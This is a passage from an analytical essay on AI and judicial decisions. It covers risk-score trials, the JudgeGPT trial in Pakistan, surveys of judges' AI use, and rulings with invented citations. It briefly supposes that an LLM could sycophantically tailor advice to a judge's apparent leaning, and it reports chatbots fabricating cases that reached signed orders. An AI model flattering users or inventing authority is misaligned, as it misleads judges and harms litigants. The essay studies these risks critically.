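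The influence looks somewhat larger as a share of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the recommendation. The judge disagreed with 30.1% of hidden recommendations and 24.5% of visible ones, so seeing the recommendation removed about 19% of disagreements, assuming it never caused the judge to disagree. This is a rough yes-or-no equivalent of the weight people give to advice, and it is lower than the third or more typical for advice about prices and quantities, though the measures aren't strictly comparable.

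The judge imposed cash bail in nearly the same share of cases without the recommendation (25.2%) as with it (25.6%). The recommendation made the judge more likely to impose cash bail in some cases and less likely in others, so comparing only the overall rates would have missed its influence.

### Did the decisions improve?

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or offends, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second error is hard to detect because nobody sees what that person would have done with a signature bond.

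Randomisation avoids this problem because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Suppose there are 700 of them in each group, and the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of them without the recommendation and to 580 with it. Unnecessary cash bail then falls from 140 cases to 120. Researchers can find this difference of 20 without knowing the figure of 700, by comparing how many people in each group got signature bonds and behaved well.

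The judge moved slightly towards the tool's recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, or in the two combined. This held for missed court dates (18% of cases), new crimes (25%) and new violent crimes (5%). The tool was harsher than the judge, and following it in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Replacing the judge with an LLM available at the time would also have made the decisions less accurate.

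The averages may hide differences between men and women. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

The trial also involved only one judge across its 1,891 cases, and that judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. Such a judge might ignore the tool to treat everyone consistently, or learn its patterns and apply them to the odd-numbered cases too. Either habit would make the PSA's measured influence too small. Raji and Liu support this with mathematical models and a simulation, not observations of the judge, so it is a reason to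 treat the estimate with caution but not to revise it.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In Kentucky, the scores came before the recommendation, rather than together with it as in Dane County. This allowed *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) to estimate the effect of the recommendation by itself.

Before June 2011, court officers who phoned judges about bail could tell them whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how the scores were calculated, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

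Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions. She compared how the rate of lenient bail changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the group with the recommendation, with how it changed for high-risk defendants, the control group. The rate rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

She then looked only at defendants near the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Their risk is almost the same, but only those with 13 or fewer got the recommendation. Even before the law, lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points more common just below the cut-off, probably because judges heard "moderate" rather than "high" and because fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation therefore seems to have raised the rate of lenient bail by 6.2 points from a base of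 16%, an increase of about 40%.

The law also required officers to mention the risk level on every call, which could explain part of the change. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40% more lenient bail in marginal cases. (Albright's 2024 version of the paper gave 50% for these cases, and later work has repeated that figure.)

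As a further check, she looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learn almost nothing new from being told that such a person is low-risk, yet telling them so still raised the rate of lenient bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### The cost of being wrong

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that release was the official advice. In her model, a judge demands money bail when:

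chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a release that goes wrong

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge counts the harm of detaining someone as 10, so the left side is 5. The chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge counts the harm to themselves from a bad release as 40, so the right side is 8 and the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation halves that harm to 20, the right side falls to 4 and the judge chooses lenient bail, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20%.

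The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have done what the law recommended. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's current abstract refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover all of these explanations.

Voters don't seem to protect judges from blame as the theory assumes. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. In two samples with 2,765 participants, people blamed the judge slightly more (by 9% of the scale) when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone. They also blamed the judge slightly more (by 6%) for ignoring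 an algorithm that had recommended prison. Neither difference appeared in a third sample. Judges could still expect that protection, and they may worry more about newspapers or political opponents than about the average voter.

Evidence from elections also supports the idea that the consequences of mistakes matter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. However, a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk people with or without an algorithm.

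In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that reforms built on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This finding and Albright's can both be right, despite seeming to conflict. If many of the people who benefited from lenient bail in Kentucky would otherwise have paid money bail and gone home, lenient bail could become much more common without greatly reducing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac also found that individual judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

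### Whose scores Virginia judges overrode

Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing statewide since the early 2000s. For drug, theft and fraud offences, the aim was to identify the lowest-risk quarter of defendants and keep them out of prison or jail, or at least shorten their time there. The judge gets a cover sheet on which a ticked box means "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and has to turn to a later page for the score.

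Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above and below the cut-off for the tick. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be in prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the defendants with a tick got the alternative punishment. Overall incarceration for these offences stayed the same, because judges became harsher with high-scoring defendants as they became more lenient with low-scoring ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

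The scores' influence also appeared to decline over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, that influence should have grown. But reading the box saved judges no work, so they had little reason to become dependent on it.

Judges overrode the scores more often for some kinds of defendants than for others. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, employment and marital status also predicted lenient overrides.

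Race also predicted overrides, which tended towards harsher sentences for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened the racial gap in sentences across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score. An earlier presentation by Albright reports that Kentucky judges similarly departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

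These patterns resemble selective adherence, since judges followed the tool more readily for some defendants than for others. Like the experiment in which the same risk assessment hurt a poor defendant and helped an affluent one, they show that identical advice can affect defendants differently. But court records don't include what the judge thought before seeing the score. The leniency towards young people is also a legal tradition, and the tool was never meant to measure blame. There is no such justification for treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently, although unrecorded differences between their cases could explain some of the gap. Most felony convictions also come from guilty pleas, so the prosecutor makes part of what looks like the judge's decision.

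### Judges who override well

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have information that the tool lacks. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study in which bail judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

Override rates, like agreement rates, can't show how much a tool influences judges without a comparison group. In Dane County, the judge departed from 15% of the signature-bond recommendations and 57% of the cash-bail recommendations without having seen any of them. The earlier figures therefore don't establish strong independence in one direction and deference in the other.

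*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the 62 judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but that is only about six judges.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges made good use of facts that the algorithm didn't consider. They were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges, who also had extra information, were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which isn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

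The result seems to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the tool, but the tools and their thresholds were different. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so following the tool would have subjected more people to cash bail even if it ranked them well. The two results don't support a general conclusion that judges should override risk tools less often, or more often.

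### Laboratory experiments

The laboratory studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also found a modest influence. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) reported that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure understates how often the advice swayed participants who disagreed with it, because it also counts cases where they already agreed and had no reason to change. If participants had disagreed with the advice in 30% of cases (an invented figure), they would have changed their predictions in almost a quarter of those cases.

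Green and Chen (2019) compared people who received algorithmic advice with a control group who didn't. The advice made predictions more accurate, but people who received it still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Rejecting good advice was therefore a problem in this experiment, as it was for most of the bail judges. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race for high-risk defendants. Participants in these studies only made predictions, so their mistakes didn't send anyone to jail.

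### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They cite the trial's null result, the frequent overrides and the scores' fading influence in Virginia, and they hope this evidence will calm fears of automation bias.

The trial found no measurable effect on the accuracy of judges' decisions, but the recommendation did change those decisions. The review obscures this by reporting that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, 70% is how often decisions matched recommendations that the judge didn't see. Frequent overrides don't show that judges catch the tool's errors, because a judge can reject half of all recommendations and still accept the wrong ones.

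The review also doesn't cite Albright's study, which found a much larger influence. The Kentucky results show that advice can change many decisions even when judges can override it with a couple of words. They don't prove over-reliance, since judges who follow a recommendation from an elected legislature aren't necessarily making a mistake.

The clearest evidence that American judges follow wrong advice comes from sentencing guidelines, an older tool. As Albright describes, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges imposed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this study as evidence of anchoring in human judges rather than of how judges respond to decision aids. Guideline sentences are measured in months, so a small influence is easier to detect in them than in a choice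 between two kinds of bail.

A narrower version of their conclusion holds. No study here found that judges accepted whatever a risk tool recommended, and the best trial found only a modest influence. This is somewhat reassuring about scores like the PSA, but that trial involved only one judge, and the review calls for more research on how overrides change over time.

### How an LLM's advice could differ

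Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded studies of document generation, so their conclusion doesn't cover models that write summaries or draft rulings. Such models could have a stronger or weaker influence on judges than a risk score does.

One difference between a risk checklist and an LLM's summary is the wording. A missed court date adds the same points to a checklist however anyone describes it, but an LLM might write that the defendant "missed a hearing" or "evaded justice", depending on the prompt and the documents in it.

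An LLM also gives reasons. A Kentucky judge could dismiss a recommendation in two words, but a judge who rejects a reasoned draft has to write another one. Because the draft saves work only if the judge accepts most of it, the judge has an incentive to accept it that Virginia's tick box did not create. Judges can easily object that a checklist leaves out much of the case, but this objection is weaker against a model that was given the whole file. But reasons can also expose an error. If the stated reason against release is a 2019 conviction, the judge can look for that conviction, whereas a bare "high risk" gives the judge nothing to check.

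The most important difference between the PSA and an LLM may be that an LLM's answer can depend on who is asking. The PSA gives a lenient judge and a strict judge the same score for the same defendant. An LLM may infer each judge's leaning from the prompt and give them opposite answers. Judges could then agree with the model almost 100% of the time even though it had changed none of their decisions, and a researcher who measured only agreement would mistake the model's sycophancy for the judges' deference.

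The Wisconsin design could be adapted to separate a model's influence on judges from its tendency to follow their views. Judges would note a provisional decision and then type their questions as usual. The system would answer every question but withhold a random half of the answers until after the final decision. Agreement between the decisions and the withheld answers would show how much the model had followed the judge. Any additional agreement when judges saw the answers would show how much the model had influenced them.

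## JudgeGPT: a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues tested a purpose-built chatbot, JudgeGPT, rather than the risk scores used in the bail and sentencing studies. Their trial involved 1,559 Pakistani trial judges and is the largest of its kind in courts so far. The researchers report that courts with more trained users resolved more cases, and they found no increase in biased language. But the trial varied judges' access and training, not the wording of prompts or the slant of answers, so it can't show whether loaded wording reached any judgment. Its chat logs do record what judges ask a model to do in their daily work.

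### How JudgeGPT answers

JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a searchable collection of 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the system turns it into search terms, retrieves the ten best-matching passages and adds them to the prompt. Footnotes in the model's answer link to those passages. This should reduce invented cases, though Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, notes that the researchers report no figures on how often the tool made things up.

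Judges cannot see or edit JudgeGPT's standing instructions, which describe it as a helpful assistant to a Pakistani judge and tell it to cite only the cases it receives. The instructions don't tell it to present both sides or to mention law that goes against the judge's apparent view.

A prompt's wording can also affect the answer through the search step, which matches keywords. A judge who asks for precedents for dismissing an injunction application, as one in the trial did, will probably get cases in which courts dismissed such applications. The model could summarise those cases accurately and still give a one-sided picture of the law. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

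### Who was in each group

The trial covered 118 district courts and had three arms. In the largest, 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute online lectures on using the tool, its risks and how to check its answers. Another 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group of 182 judges took only the general course.

Mehmood and colleagues changed the trial's design after registering it in January 2024. They had planned to train about 800 judges in two rounds, with the second group serving as a control until its training began. In February they randomly assigned 979 judges, 487 to immediate training and 492 to wait until September. More judges then asked to join. The researchers' April 2024 update describes a new random draw that mixed the waiting judges with 205 newcomers, but the October design document omits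 this draw and puts all 492 in the September course. In October they randomly divided 580 later volunteers among the three arms, with 218 getting targeted training.

The control group therefore consisted entirely of later volunteers, while most of the trained judges had signed up early. The early volunteers rated their workload higher than the later ones (about 6.5 out of 10 compared with 6.1) and were more confident in their legal research (6.7 compared with 6.2). Comparing all the trained judges with the control group therefore partly means comparing early volunteers with later ones.

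This may have affected the results. The share of judges who said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week was 21 percentage points higher among those trained first than in the control group. Among those trained last, whose comparison with the control group was properly random, it was 8 points higher, with a standard error of 7. The smaller difference could be due to chance, or to the shorter time these judges had used the tool.

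In the control group, about 55% of judges said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT plus training against whatever chatbots judges were already using, so any bias that JudgeGPT shares with those chatbots is harder to detect.

### Use of the tool and cases resolved

Training made a large difference to how much judges used JudgeGPT. By week 40, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with access and the general course. The October design document says that judges in the general-course arm also saw a warning about invented answers in the tool, which might have put some of them off. Use later declined from 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, when about 1,500 people had accounts.

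The table shows the main estimates for access with targeted training and 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The first two rows show the estimated effect in a district where 20% of judges, the median share, were in the group trained first.

| Outcome | Average for comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per district and year | 29,201 | +1,848 (6.3%) | +1,612 to +2,083 |
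| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | 19.4 | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
| Share of judgment text classified as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +16.7 |
| Later judgments preferred to earlier ones | 42% | +16.9 points | −0.3 to +34.1 |
| Gender bias score (0–3) | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias score (0–3) | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

The estimated increase in resolved cases is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Pakistan publishes these figures by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared 2024 with earlier years to see whether resolved cases rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had received early training.

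That share is only partly random. Suppose 16 of 40 judges volunteer in one district and 4 of 40 in another. If half the volunteers in each are randomly assigned to training, the shares are 20% and 5%. Almost all of that difference comes from how many judges volunteered, and courts with many keen judges may have been about to speed up without the training. The analysis controls for the numbers of sitting judges and vacancies but not for the number of volunteers.

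Districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand and had followed similar trends, which supports the comparison. But the number of cases closed nationally rose by 50% in 2024, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million. Whatever caused that jump could have affected districts unevenly.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe, even though a tool that saves hours of research could help judges finish more cases. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved about 462 extra cases a year, a third more than before. That is about 355 extra cases in 40 weeks, but these judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in that time, some of them for course assignments, which works out to more than one extra case per prompt.

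There may also be a problem with the data. The summary statistics give the share of trained judges as 1.68 on average, with a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the main analysis used the same values, the 6.3% figure is wrong. Another version of the analysis used the logarithm of the number of trained judges and still found a positive effect, but it was only marginally significant.

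*An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, an article by The Decoder, leads with a saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent. This figure depends on the same estimate of cases per judge and on the assumption that courts would employ fewer judges, which nobody observed. It also leaves out the labour cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### Did the judgments get better or worse?

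The appeal rate hardly changed, so there is no sign that judges rushed cases in ways that provoked more appeals. But the rate is weak evidence of whether they decided correctly. It covers only appeals within the district courts, and the High Courts' reversals will take years to appear. Parties may also accept a wrong judgment because they can't afford to appeal or because its reasons are well written.

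To assess the writing, Mehmood and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers also compared 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time and each other's 73.0% of the time. The model therefore predicted a lawyer's choice about as well as another lawyer did, but not very well, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

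The sample is a bigger weakness. The researchers had registered a plan to use a random sample of judgments from before and after the training, but they used ones that judges had submitted through the course. Judges could pick their best work, and those who had just learned to polish text with AI had more reason to submit polished text. The quality comparison covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of both JudgeGPT arms found no significant effect.

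### How the bias scores work

GPT-5-mini also scored each judgment for two kinds of bias, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Gender bias meant reasoning against women or support for conservative gender norms. Pro-Muslim bias meant invoking Islamic legal or moral authority beyond what the case required. The model's instructions were to cite specific language and not to infer bias from the type of case, so routine use of Islamic family law, for example, would not count. Mehmood and colleagues scored 4,252 judgments and averaged each judge's scores after the course, which gave them 487 judges to compare.

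Neither score changed significantly, but the confidence intervals include effects large enough to matter. The upper limit for gender bias is an increase of 0.16, about 60% of the control group's average.

Averaging over all judgments also dilutes any change, because gender was relevant in only about 39% of them. If AI raised the gender score by 0.2 in those cases and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.08, well within the interval. Analysing only those cases would give a clearer answer. The lawyers' check covered writing quality, but the paper reports no similar check of the bias scores.

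More fundamentally, the scores measure the language of judgments, not their outcomes. If a judge started refusing maintenance to more divorced women but wrote each refusal in neutral legal prose, the gender score would stay at 0. The score could even fall if JudgeGPT removed a sexist remark from a judgment but left its biased outcome unchanged. Liu and Li's experiments in China suggest this is a real risk, since judges there could defend biased decisions with ordinary legal arguments.

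The paper's conclusion refers to an absence of bias in "case outcomes" as well as language, but the paper reports no test of who won. The registration had mentioned that the court data might reveal win rates and conviction rates. A much better test would compare how often women won in similar family cases before and after the training. Even then, an unchanged average could hide changes in individual cases, as it did for cash bail in Wisconsin.

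### What judges asked for

The chat logs cover 805 judges. A model sorted their conversations by task and by what the judge seemed to want, using only the judges' prompts. The shares below are averages across judges.

| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving the judge's text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding cases or statutes | 12% |
| Helping to decide a case | 8% |
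| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4% |

In most conversations, judges asked for information. But in about 18%, they delegated a substantial part of their job by giving JudgeGPT the facts and asking it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the decision. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail.

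Such requests are the clearest opportunities for deference, because the judge asks for an outcome without stating a view. But they don't show that judges deferred, since a judge who rejected the answer would have left the same prompt in the logs. Judges asked for feedback on their own drafts or reasoning in only about 4% of conversations, so they rarely used the model to look for mistakes in a decision.

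Summaries were rare, but one judge told IEEE Spectrum that they now ask JudgeGPT for "the crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it. If the summary leaves out an exception, this judge may never learn of it.

Some of the published prompts also already point towards a result. One judge asked JudgeGPT to rewrite an order and to stress that courts could no longer hear that kind of claim. The judge may have had good legal grounds for this, and a few examples can't show how common such prompts are. The researchers sorted prompts by task and intention, but not by whether they favoured one side. They could still do so, which would give the first estimate of how often judges' real prompts are slanted.

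### Deciding first and writing with AI

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising, and less for general legal questions, than judges who took the general course. Mehmood and colleagues also think the training made judges more confident about reaching a decision and then asking the AI to implement it. The Decoder says more strongly that trained judges were more likely to decide cases themselves and use AI only for the writing.

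The evidence for this depends on a category called "judge-specified tasks", in which the judge has already made every decision and the AI only writes the text. The category includes requests to correct grammar, and the training encouraged judges to use JudgeGPT for editing, so the category would grow even if no judge changed how they decided cases.

Delegation can also make up a smaller share of a judge's prompts but happen more often. Suppose a judge without targeted training writes 50 prompts and delegates in 22% of them, while a judge with the training writes 200 and delegates in 16% (both percentages are invented). The trained judge delegates 32 times, compared with 11 for the other judge. IEEE Spectrum reports that training reduced the proportion of inappropriate delegation, but litigants would care more about the number of cases in which it happened.

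If trained judges do decide first more often, they should be less likely to defer to the model on the outcome. But AI-written reasons may then reinforce their first view, a concern Liu and Li raise about judges in Shenzhen.

Whether it did so depends on what the judge delegates. A judge who writes the reasons and asks for better grammar has still had to find out whether the decision "will write", meaning whether written reasons can support it. A judge who types "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order", an example from the researchers' classification guide, may skip that test. Both requests count as judge-specified tasks. The logs contain enough information to split this category by whether the judge supplied any reasons, which would show which habit the training encouraged.

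The shift towards text improvement suggests that at least some of the change was harmless editing. The judgments are weak evidence for this. The estimated increase in AI-generated text was 28 percentage points for judges who took the general course and 9 for those who had targeted training. Judges with targeted training may therefore have kept more of their own writing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

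### Randomising the wording

The researchers run the software that passes judges' prompts to the model, so they could test the effect of prompt wording, which this trial left out. When a judge asked about a pending case, the software would randomly send the model either the judge's own prompt or a neutral version. For example, "explain why this bail application fails" would become "give the best arguments for and against bail". No litigant would face a deliberately slanted answer, because the software would only change prompts to make them more balanced.

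For every case, including those where the prompt went through unchanged, a separate model would label which side the judge's original wording favoured. The researchers would then compare the rulings:

effect of wording = share of rulings for the favoured side with the original prompt − share with the neutral prompt

If the favoured side won 56% of cases with the original prompts and 52% with the neutral ones, the wording would account for 4 percentage points. The rest of the lean towards that side could reflect the judges' own views or the merits of the cases. Comparing the model's answers to the original and neutral prompts would show how much of the slant in the wording reached the output, and so whether it was lost there or when the judge decided the case.

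Reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take about 2,400 cases in each group. That seems feasible, since JudgeGPT handled about 135,000 conversations in 27 months, though many were general questions not tied to a case. The researchers would also need each conversation's case number and the final ruling, neither of which the current analysis uses.

The system could also ask judges for a provisional decision first, as in the adapted Wisconsin design. It would do so in only a random half of cases, because writing down a view might change how judges use the advice. Some judges would notice that they had asked for one side's arguments and received both, and might ask again. The logs would record these repeated requests, which would be useful evidence of how hard judges work to get the answer they want.

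The researchers could do part of the work without a new trial. They could rerun the old prompts in their original and neutral wording, several times each, and measure how much the answers change. They could also compare JudgeGPT's replies with the judgments that followed, a comparison their registration proposed but the 2026 paper does not report. Matching passages would show which parts of the model's text judges kept, but not whether they would have decided differently without it.

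## Unchecked AI text in rulings and the rules courts have made

In the Pakistani trial, researchers could record what judges typed because all the judges used the same tool, which the researchers ran. Elsewhere, judges and their staff mostly pick their own tools, so the evidence comes from surveys and from rulings where something visibly went wrong. Both concern the last step, when a model's text reaches a ruling. They show how many judges use AI and whether anyone checked its output, but very little about how people worded the prompts or whether the output changed the result.

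### How many judges use AI

The best figures are for US federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 judges, randomly sampled from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. Only 112 of them (22.3%) replied.

About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. In the control group of the Pakistani trial, about 55% used AI weekly, though those judges had volunteered for a course on technology and law.

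| Task | US federal judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as opinions | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Since 110 judges answered this question, 1.8% is two people. Even if the 110 were perfectly representative of federal judges, the true share who draft orders or opinions with AI could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so. Fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers, ticking "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used particular AI tools, including three who reported weekly use.

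A bigger problem is that judges may not know how their own staff use AI. About 40% reported that their staff use it for legal research, and two wrote that they weren't sure whether or how their staff use it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake. A third of judges allow their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibit it, and 24% have no official policy.

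The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) was a much smaller study of keener users. Its 22 volunteer judges had access to nine specialised AI tools for 14 weeks. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 15 used the tools at least several times a week. Seventeen used them to revise text, and ten used them for legal research.

### Orders that nobody checked

On 30 June 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, published a flawed opinion in a securities case. The defence lawyers pointed out mistakes on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the school. Someone had then published an early draft before it went through the usual review.

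By then, much the same thing had happened in Mississippi. Wingate (2025), also a federal judge, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" for a temporary restraining order. His chambers published an early draft by mistake and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, references to people unconnected to the case, and invented quotations from defendants. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) adds that Wingate's order got the parties' names wrong and contained allegations that were not in the complaint.

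Wingate says none of this affected his core legal reasoning or the result. That may be true, but it is his own assessment. The letters also share some identical sentences, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed", so they are less independent than they look.

In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a man had obtained a divorce after announcing the case in a newspaper instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the trial court to set the divorce aside, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that a DeKalb County judge signed the order in May 2024.

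In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals said the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. She had already cited the same two cases in her written response to the wife's request, so the judge had two chances to notice they were fake. On appeal, she submitted a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court fined her $2,500, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

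Judges were signing orders written by one side's lawyer long before chatbots, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, notes that this is common in many American state courts. A party's prompt can therefore influence a ruling without the judge using an AI tool, and no survey of judges' AI use would count it. The fine doesn't seem to have ended the practice. In June 2026, the appeal court found the same kind of problem in another Georgia order drafted by a lawyer (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

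AI use is least certain in the case with the most money at stake. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that do not exist. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment was for more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada cases. Nobody has confirmed that the judge or anyone else used AI.

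In the Neals, Wingate and *Shahid* cases, the parties or their lawyers spotted the errors. They had a motive to look up every citation, and a missing case is easy to prove. Errors that no one has a reason to look for will stay hidden. National Magazine makes the same point about Canadian statistics on fake citations, which count only the ones a judge or other adjudicator caught and wrote about.

### What an invented citation proves

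An invented citation in a signed ruling proves that nobody who handled the text looked the case up. AI models are by far the most likely source of a plausible case that never existed, but the citation doesn't prove that a model wrote it. Watkins suspected AI but made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order.

It proves even less about whether the model affected the outcome. The judge might have decided for the husband at the hearing and then signed whatever the husband's lawyer sent. The fake cases would then have supplied reasons for a decision already made. Or the judge might have been undecided until the lawyer's brief seemed to show that the law was on the husband's side. The order would look the same either way. The appeal court did not decide which side should have won, because it couldn't meaningfully review reasons based on fake cases.

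A Quebec arbitration shows that a ruling's text can be flawed without its outcome being wrong. In August 2025 an arbitrator rejected a payment claim against the province's health agency because the claimants had missed a contractual deadline for giving notice. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists three non-existent court cases, a fake academic article and a non-existent arbitral award in the arbitrator's analysis, along with a real decision that didn't support his point.

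The claimants asked the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), the province's Superior Court, to annul the award. They argued first that the result was unlawful. The court disagreed because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in 2012, in a real case that the arbitrator could have used to support the same result. But another arbitrator had decided the same question differently, so this result was not inevitable.

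The court annulled the award anyway. The parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide their dispute and give reasons, but every authority he relied on in his analysis was invented or didn't support him. The court concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. It also quoted an appeal court's earlier observation that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong. The Shenzhen system may weaken this check on first impressions.

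The court's finding of delegation goes a little further than the evidence, because the same false citations could have appeared if the arbitrator had studied the file, decided alone and used a model only to write the reasons. But the court considered writing the reasons part of his job, so handing over that task was enough to count as delegation. The court added that an award might stand if the AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

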